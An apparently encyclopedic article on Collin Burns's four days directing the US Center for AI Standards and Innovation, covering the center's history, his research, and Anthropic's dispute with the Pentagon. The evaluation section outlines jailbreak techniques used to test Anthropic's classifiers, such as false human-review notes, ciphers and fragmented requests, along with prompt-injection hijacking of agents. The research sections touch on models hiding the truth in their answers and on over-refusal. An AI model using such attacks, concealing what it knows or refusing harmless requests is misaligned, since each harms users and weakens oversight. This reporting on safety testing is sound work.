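# Collin Burns's four days as director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, April 2026

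## The federal AI testing center and who ran it before April 2026

In April 2026 the US Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced AI models. According to the Washington Post, he started on Monday 20 April and was asked to resign on Thursday 23 April. The same day, Commerce named Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Donald Trump's first term, to replace him.

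CAISI was then less than three years old and had changed its name once. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. Much of CAISI's work is model evaluation, which means structured tests of what an AI model can do, such as finding software flaws or helping to make weapons. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable at any given time.

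### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The office began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced on 1 November 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The Department of Commerce (2023) wanted the institute to lead the government's work on AI safety, especially by evaluating the most advanced models. It also asked for standards on safety, security and testing, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study new risks. Commerce expected the institute to work with its British counterpart and similar bodies in other allied countries.

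Its budget was small. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set up the institute. In November 2026 the budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's institute had, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

Neither the institute nor its successor, CAISI, could license a model or block its release. The Associated Press compared this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. AI companies took part in testing voluntarily. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help the institute with its guidelines and standards, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not. The Biden administration wanted developers to share safety test results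 with the government, but sharing them did not amount to asking permission to release a model.

Trump's return to office in January 2025 put the institute's survival in doubt. In February, Fortune reported that planned layoffs might end it, because most of its staff were recent hires still on probation. The administration also left it out of that month's AI summit in Paris. By late May, the administration planned to keep the office and rename it. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft press release that gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

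The name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 no longer included the word "safety". He explained, according to MeriTalk, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He added that CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems remained "secure to our national security standards", as quoted in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by Harvard's Kennedy School, found the language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick was freeing companies from standards and holding them to standards in the same statement. Lutnick also gave a more practical purpose, quoted by CIO Dive, which was for Commerce to use its scientific expertise to understand fast-developing AI systems and find vulnerabilities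 in both American and foreign ones.

The renaming changed the center's tone more than its testing. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, a newsletter written that week, concluded that the center would do much of the same work, including unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick's announcement did narrow the list of dangers, saying CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that it left out loss of control, the possibility that an AI system escapes human direction. Foreign systems became a larger concern. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the center would also look into "malign foreign influence" exerted through adversaries' AI. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's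 primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, a friendlier posture than the old name suggested.

Some in the administration seemed to want less government testing than that. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told an industry audience that once NIST had produced standards, companies could "do all the evals that they ever imagined" (FedScoop). But in its AI Action Plan, published the day before, the White House had called for the government to build and maintain national-security evaluations and to test Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI was doing both by March 2026, judging by a NIST slide presentation (2026). It also chaired a task force on AI testing whose members included the National Security Agency and the departments of energy and homeland security.

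### How an evaluation works

CAISI's work on Anthropic's safeguards is an example of what the center does with a cooperating company. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic's own account from September 2025, describes work on a defense system called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic uses the system to detect and stop jailbreaks, which are tricks users try to get a model to do what its safeguards forbid.

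An evaluation of this kind starts with an agreement. Anthropic says its agreement is voluntary, and that the relationship began with consultations and grew into continuing tests. According to NIST's presentation, CAISI's memoranda of understanding usually give the center privileged access to a company's models before and after release, and have both sides share results in confidence. The company also waives its terms of service, because testers who try to jailbreak a model would otherwise violate them.

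Anthropic gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, early versions of its classifiers, which they tested on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before public release. They received versions of the models with different levels of protection, from none to full. Anthropic also shared documents describing how the safeguards worked, their known weaknesses, and the specific requests its policies prohibited. Testers could see the classifiers' scores in real time, so they knew how close each attempt had come to triggering the safeguards.

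The testers then attacked several configurations, which let them first develop an attack against an unguarded model and then refine it against progressively stronger defenses. A false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers entirely. Other attacks took more work, such as hiding harmful requests in ciphers or breaking forbidden text into fragments that each looked harmless. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many different requests, and an automated system that improved weak attacks by repeated trial.

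The company gets back findings it can act on. At critical stages, the center and Anthropic were in daily contact. Anthropic patched the false-review flaw and responded to the universal jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards rather than fixing that one exploit. The center had no licensing power, and Anthropic decided for itself what to repair and when to release.

Anthropic had an interest in presenting the partnership well. Its account does not specify which flaws the American team found and which the British team found, or how many attacks failed. The account is still fairly strong evidence that the testing had technical substance, since a company gains little by inventing embarrassing flaws in its own defenses.

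Other evaluations measure a model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. CAISI runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and works with other agencies on tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It also studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and measured how easily planted instructions could hijack an agent. A separate program repeatedly varies the attacks that work to measure how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST reported that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than leading American ones. The first hijacking results date from January 2025, before the center was renamed, another sign that its technical program continued under the new name.

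### The directors, and Paul Christiano

NIST announced on 7 February 2024 that Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, had named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director (NIST, 2024). Kelly had been special assistant to the president for economic policy. Her job was to manage the institute and coordinate it with the rest of the government, while Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, ran the technical programs as chief technology officer (ANSI, *Advancing AI Initiatives, Secretary of Commerce Announces Key Executive Leadership*, 2024). Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. She left on 5 February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

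The institute's best-known recruit from AI research was Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety rather than its director. Axios (2024) reported his appointment on 16 April 2024 and said he would design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that concern national security. He had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to behave as people intend. There he helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* also credits him with founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and starting a program of independent model testing that later moved to the evaluation group METR.

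In March 2024, before his appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it, according to at least two anonymous sources. They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the far future deserves priority. Staff feared for the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process, and Raimondo reportedly chose him herself. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had already complained to NIST about the lack of transparency around a possible research grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank with its own links to effective altruism.

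Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden's order required, and elsewhere he welcomed fast hiring. But he also understood why measurement scientists were apprehensive about tests for hypothetical dangers, and hoped Raimondo would reconsider if her choice drove good people out. It is unclear how widespread the revolt was. The technology site Ars Technica, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the VentureBeat report controversial and treated the staff opposition as rumor. Raimondo appointed Christiano the following month anyway. The reported complaint was about his beliefs on AI risk and had little to do with his past employment at OpenAI.

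Who ran the office after Kelly is much less clear. In June 2025 NIST briefed its advisory committee on the creation of CAISI and on several acting appointments across the agency, but named no head for the new center. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, less than four weeks before Burns started, NIST introduced Andrew Kane as CAISI's chief of staff and again named no director. Сизов (2026) writes in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian news article, that the investor David Sacks ran CAISI before Burns. Nothing from NIST supports this claim, and Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, so the article probably confuses the two offices.

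Burns started fourteen and a half months after Kelly left. CAISI probably had no permanent director during that time, though someone may well have served as acting head, and no official statement establishes who. The center was also short of staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to join as federal employees or guest researchers, and in March 2026 NIST was asking its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

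### Who appoints the director

In practice, the Commerce Department has chosen the center's director. Raimondo named Kelly, and in April 2026 a Commerce spokesman told Mitchell that Fall "has been selected", without saying by whom. The director of NIST, one level up, requires Senate confirmation. Axios (2025) reported that Craig Burkhardt was serving as acting NIST director, for at most 210 days from the vacancy, and that Trump had not yet nominated anyone.

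No official statement settles whether the Senate or the White House has a formal say in choosing CAISI's director, but there are reasons to doubt that the Senate does. VentureBeat described Christiano's post as non-political, and MeriTalk reported that in April 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was still calling for a law to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. Because Congress has not yet written the office into law, its director is unlikely to need Senate confirmation.

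The Commerce Department created the institute at President Biden's direction and reshaped it at President Trump's. Because the commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure, the White House could act through the secretary against a director it disliked, without needing formal power over the post. According to the Washington Post, the White House intervened in Burns's case after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal battle with the administration.

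## Collin Burns's career and research

Burns had worked at Anthropic for about sixteen months when the Commerce Department chose him. MeriTalk reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him as a member of technical staff there from December 2024. Nearly all of his public record is technical papers.

### From speedcubing to Anthropic

Burns first made the news in April 2015, when he solved a standard Rubik's cube in 5.253 seconds at a competition in Doylestown, Pennsylvania. *Collin Burns in 5.253 seconds sets Rubik's Cube time record* (2015) reported the time as a world record. Mats Valk of the Netherlands had held the old record, 5.55 seconds, since 2013, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Local teen breaks Rubik's Cube world record*. Entrepreneur's *Watch This Whiz Kid Solve a Rubik's Cube* described Burns as a 15-year-old who wanted to become a theoretical physicist, so he would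 have been about 26 when he started at CAISI.

The speedcuber and the AI researcher are the same person. On his personal website, Burns lists the record below four of his AI papers and adds that he won a national championship and set a continental record.

The website lists no employers or degrees, so the affiliations on his papers are the best guide to the years in between. He was at Columbia University in September 2020 and at the University of California, Berkeley, by March 2021. He was still at Berkeley in December 2022, funded by an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship for doctoral students. It is unclear whether he finished a doctorate. By December 2023 he was at OpenAI, and a year later he moved to Anthropic.

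An online bibliography of computer science lists at least 13 papers by Collin Burns between 2019 and 2026. The earliest are about explaining the decisions of opaque models. Several from 2021 introduce datasets, including one of programming challenges and one of legal contracts. His best-known work begins with two tests of what language models know and can do.

### MMLU and MATH

Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the benchmark now known as MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options,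 so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

Most models in 2020 scored close to chance, including the three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The largest version reached 43.9%. The best result was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had trained specifically to answer questions. People recruited online got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on what they called an educated guess.

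GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between subjects, with 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry. It could complete a sentence stating the order of arithmetic operations and then fail to apply it to a simple calculation. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, and in some subjects its average confidence was 24 percentage points away from its accuracy.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested a harder skill in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. MATH has 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. A model must write its final answer in a marked box instead of choosing from options, and a program checks whether that answer is equivalent to the correct one. Early models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students each tried 20 problems, with an hour and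 no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the rate they had seen, a model would need around 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to reach 40%. They concluded that progress would require new algorithms rather than bigger models. In June 2022, Google reported just over 50% for its Minerva model, which had 540 billion parameters, fewer than the forecast by a factor of more than 10^23. The extrapolation poorly predicted when models would improve, but the conclusion about algorithms was largely right. One technique that helped was having a model write out its reasoning before answering, which had lowered scores in the 2021 experiments.

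Models also came close to the top of MMLU. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the expert estimate. Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart, and they move to harder material. *MathNet* (2026), for example, collects 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of them and GPT-5 solved 69.3%. Both of Burns's benchmarks are therefore obsolete as measures of the frontier, though they were very influential. *Jacob Steinhardt*, LawZero's short biography of one of the co-authors, calls MMLU the most common benchmark for measuring AI capabilities. The source isn't neutral, but the claim is reasonable for the early 2020s.

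### Reading answers from inside a model

A benchmark needs an answer key, which people may not be able to supply for some questions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues worried that ordinary training would go wrong on such questions. A model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human mistakes, and one trained to please human raters may make mistakes that the raters cannot detect. In both cases the model might still represent the truth internally, so they looked for it there instead of in the model's output.

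Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, starts with a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", so exactly one is true. The researchers run both through the language model and record its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. These lists differ partly simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for the "No" states.

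They then train a probe, a very small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts it into a probability that the text is true. The language model itself does not change. Nobody tells the probe which answers are correct. Training adjusts its weights to minimize a penalty, or loss, that has two terms:

consistency = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))²

confidence = (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

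Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the "Yes" and "No" texts. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence term is zero when either probability is zero.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes, cats are mammals" a probability of 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. To get a final answer, the researchers average p(yes) with 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85, so the answer is yes. A few other pairs of values show why the loss needs both terms:

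| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe could reach zero loss on the consistency term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, or on the confidence term alone by calling every text false. The last row shows that swapping true and false throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so training finds a dividing line without establishing which side is true. Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways and kept the better result, though they also described how one might identify the true side without labels.

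They tested the method on six language models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and choosing the right ending for a story. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the same datasets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models and correcting for their bias toward particular answers. The probe's accuracy also varied about half as much as prompting's when the wording of the prompt changed. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the method missed a good deal of the information in the hidden states.

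In another experiment, the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected. The accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when the researchers prompted it directly, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that UnifiedQA represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, but the unfamiliar format may simply have confused it, since a footnote reports that it behaved much the same when the opening questions had correct answers. The researchers did not test models that lie deliberately, because they knew of no good way to set up such a test.

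Critics of the method objected that nothing in the loss refers to truth. If a prompt describes a character with an opinion on every question, whether the character agrees with a text also flips when the answer in the text changes from "Yes" to "No", so a probe that tracked the character's opinions perfectly would have a loss of zero. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues showed that the probe could end up labeling texts by such an opinion, according to a summary in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026).

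Burns and his co-authors had some evidence that their probes had found something general. A probe trained on one task often worked well on another with quite different labels. Training on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately, so the probe is unlikely to have learned only the quirks of one dataset. But it could still have learned a feature that usually matches the truth, such as what most people believe, which would differ from the truth where people are wrong.

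### Weak supervisors and strong students

At OpenAI, Burns worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Such systems did not exist, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model to represent the human and a large one to represent the superhuman system.

In the experiment, the researchers first train a small model on correct answers and have it label a new set of examples. They then train a large model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers and use its score as the ceiling for how well the student could have done.

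If the student merely imitated its supervisor, it would do no better than the small model. The hope was that a large model already has the relevant knowledge from its original training, and that even flawed labels would be enough to indicate which task it should perform. To measure this, the paper defines the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

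If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75, or 75%, of the gap. A result of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matched the ceiling model despite the flawed labels.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and commonsense reasoning, the students nearly always beat their supervisors. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019.

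Burns and colleagues recovered more of the gap by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the supervisor's label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The extra term slightly hurt performance when the supervisor and student were close in size.

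Chess puzzles, in which the models had to find the best first move, were harder. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the difference in size was small. Larger students recovered less of the gap, the opposite of the pattern on the language tasks. Training in stages helped, with a small model supervising a slightly larger one, which then supervised a still larger one.

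The weakest results were on reward modeling, the task closest to real practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on a reward model, which predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The paper concludes that ordinary human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models.

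The authors acknowledged other limits. No method worked in every setting, and they presented their techniques as proofs of concept rather than methods to deploy. During development, they checked their methods against the correct answers many times, which can make the results look better than they are, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later.

They saw deeper problems with the analogy. A future model will have learned a great deal about how humans think, so it may imitate human errors much more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. GPT-4 was also trained on large amounts of human writing that showed how to do the tasks. Knowledge beyond the human level would have no such examples in the training data and might be harder to draw out. Both differences suggest that the experiment could be easier than the real problem, which makes the encouraging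 language results less reassuring.

### Work at Anthropic

Two papers show what Burns worked on after joining Anthropic. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to train a model on labels it generates itself, without any human answers. Burns is listed eleventh of fifteen authors, which suggests a supporting role, but the work is a direct successor to his 2022 paper.

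The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives a higher score to sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others, on the theory that such labels express a single idea, such as whether a solution is correct. It also penalizes contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same mathematics problem "true". Without that penalty, giving every example the same label would score well. The search usually starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time, mostly keeping changes that improve the overall score.

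On tests of truthfulness and grade-school mathematics, models trained this way did about as well as models trained on correct answers. Wen and colleagues wrote that they first thought the results were too good to be true, and one of them reproduced the findings independently with different code. They also tested the method on a task people do poorly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators.

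The largest experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The researchers trained one version of an assistant with a reward model based on the unsupervised labels, and another with a reward model based on the human labels Anthropic used in production. The two did about equally well on average, though the unsupervised version was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

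The method fails when the model has no reason to think of the relevant idea. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance. This limitation is important for safety because people may well want a model to follow a rule it would not come up with on its own.

Burns's last paper before his appointment was closer to ordinary product testing. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, February 2026), on which Burns was fifth of six authors, examines odd habits that models pick up from their training data. Developers assemble this data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behavior, and a model may learn to associate the behavior with an accidental feature of the collection. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13.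 It replied that this was incorrect, then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer.

The paper introduces an automated tool, SURF, that looks for such failures without access to a model's inner workings. A tester describes the kind of failure to look for, such as refusing a harmless request. One language model writes hundreds of prompts that combine different features, and the model under test answers them. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how badly it fails. The tool then writes new prompts using the features that produced the highest scores and repeats the process up to about twenty times.

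The team found failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the search for unnecessary refusals, all 75 of the final examples were genuine failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the tool was searching for the worst cases, these figures reflect how easily it could find failures, not how often the models fail in everyday use. Burns had helped document flaws in Anthropic's own models and its competitors' about two months before the government chose him to run an office that does similar work.

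### Where this research stands in 2026

Other researchers have continued both lines of work, partly by trying to explain mathematically why the methods succeed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived limits on how well a student can do, which depend heavily on the quality of the supervisor. It also warned against training the student too long on flawed labels, consistent with the OpenAI team's experiments. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training keeps moving a model toward the correct feature until the model has almost fully learned it.

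*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for why methods like Anthropic's work. A model trained on a small number of correct labels can fit them too closely and do badly on new examples. Requiring the labels to be coherent keeps the model close to what it learned from its far larger original training data, which can make up for the lack of correct labels.

There are also modest practical gains. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters labeled the data used to train models 14 and 28 times its size on human preferences in four subject areas. On an automated measure of preference, the resulting models averaged 56.6%, compared with 53.9% for models trained on human labels and 55.8% for an earlier weak-to-strong method.

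The most serious doubts come from Canavan and colleagues, who stress-tested Burns's 2022 probe and several later methods. They argued that earlier evaluations had been too easy, so they built harder ones. In some, they added a distracting feature to mathematics problems, such as a character who agrees with one of the proposed solutions. In others, nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as when searching for rare malicious code among mostly harmless programs. They also mixed in political opinions, which have no correct answer, to test whether the methods would be suitably unsure.

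No method performed reliably well on any of these tests. When a dataset contained two features that could be detected, most methods found the more prominent one, regardless of which one the prompt specified. Combining methods helped only partly. Fabien Roger of Anthropic, a co-author, had also worked on the 2025 paper with Burns, so the criticism came partly from within the same research program. As of early 2026, these techniques could extract a good deal of knowledge from a model under favorable conditions, but nobody could rely on them to reveal the truth where humans cannot check it.

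### Qualifications for the CAISI post

Burns was well qualified for the technical side of CAISI's work. He had co-written well-known benchmarks for mathematics and general knowledge, as well as one for programming, and the center runs similar tests. His research on drawing out what models know was also relevant, because a tester who fails to get a model's best performance will underestimate what it can do and, in a national security evaluation, could miss a dangerous ability. The 2026 paper gave him experience of testing competing companies' models from the outside.

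CAISI also tests cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but none of the 13 papers in Burns's bibliography is mainly about these. He may have dealt with such risks in unpublished work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

There is much less evidence that he was ready to run a government office. His papers and website mention no government post, and his LinkedIn title at Anthropic was that of a researcher or engineer, not a manager. He was the first of twelve authors on the weak-to-strong paper, but it credits ten of them as primary authors and describes the project as joint, so his place in the list is little evidence that he managed people. Chris Fall, by contrast, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior management posts at the Office of Naval Research, MeriTalk reported. He had then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical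 research.

A CAISI director could delegate part of the job. Elizabeth Kelly had left the technical programs to Elham Tabassi. Burns would have needed the opposite arrangement, with an experienced administrator to handle the budget, hiring and relations with other agencies. Andrew Kane, the chief of staff, might have taken on much of that work.

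## The dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration up to April 2026

By 20 April 2026, when Burns reportedly started at CAISI, Anthropic had been in public conflict with the Trump administration for six months and in court against it for six weeks. Mitchell thought Burns's hiring was significant because he came from Anthropic. The dispute began over regulation and became much more serious when the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions.

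### The argument over regulation in 2025

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Sacks complained that Anthropic had stirred up a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

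Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that the company had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and was working for the Pentagon. The one amendment it had opposed in Trump's main budget bill was a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Amodei said he would prefer one national standard, but he thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The bill exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

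The exemption answers the charge of hurting startups fairly well, since the bill applied to Anthropic but not to its smaller competitors. It is less persuasive to anyone who thought states should not regulate AI at all. Amodei also defended the company's hiring, saying it had recruited both Republicans and Democrats and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. The politics of Anthropic's staff were therefore a sensitive subject well before Burns's appointment. The investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side, and Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, described a growing rift in Silicon Valley.

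### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's relations with the military were much better at that point. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's March 2026 *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* describes them in detail, based largely on sworn statements by Anthropic's executives that the government mostly did not dispute. ("DoW" is the Department of War, a name the Defense Department now also uses.) Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since November 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work that could analyze top-secret documents. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, according to Anthropic, Claude Gov's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of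 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted every version of Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those two. In a Department of War (2026) memo dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. He considered military AI a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

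The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the military decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Its officials also found the two limits too vague to rely on, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

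Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he accepted that the military makes military decisions and gave a separate reason for each limit. He thought surveillance law was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have met his objection. He thought that weapons able to select and attack targets without a person might one day be critical to national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

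Amodei also pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He did not claim that Anthropic had a right to the contract, and he wrote that the company would help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings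 with Anthropic.

Leaders of rival AI companies reacted differently. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, questioned the Pentagon's threats and said he mostly trusted Anthropic, while Elon Musk wrote that it "hates Western Civilization". Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked whether politics was driving national security decisions. Several agencies quickly obeyed Trump's order. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed Claude from its AI platform.

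Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary could sabotage or subvert them through the supplier's products. It dates from 2011, when Congress was worried that suppliers might slip counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 also let the Pentagon bar Anthropic as a supplier. The government had never before given an American company this designation.

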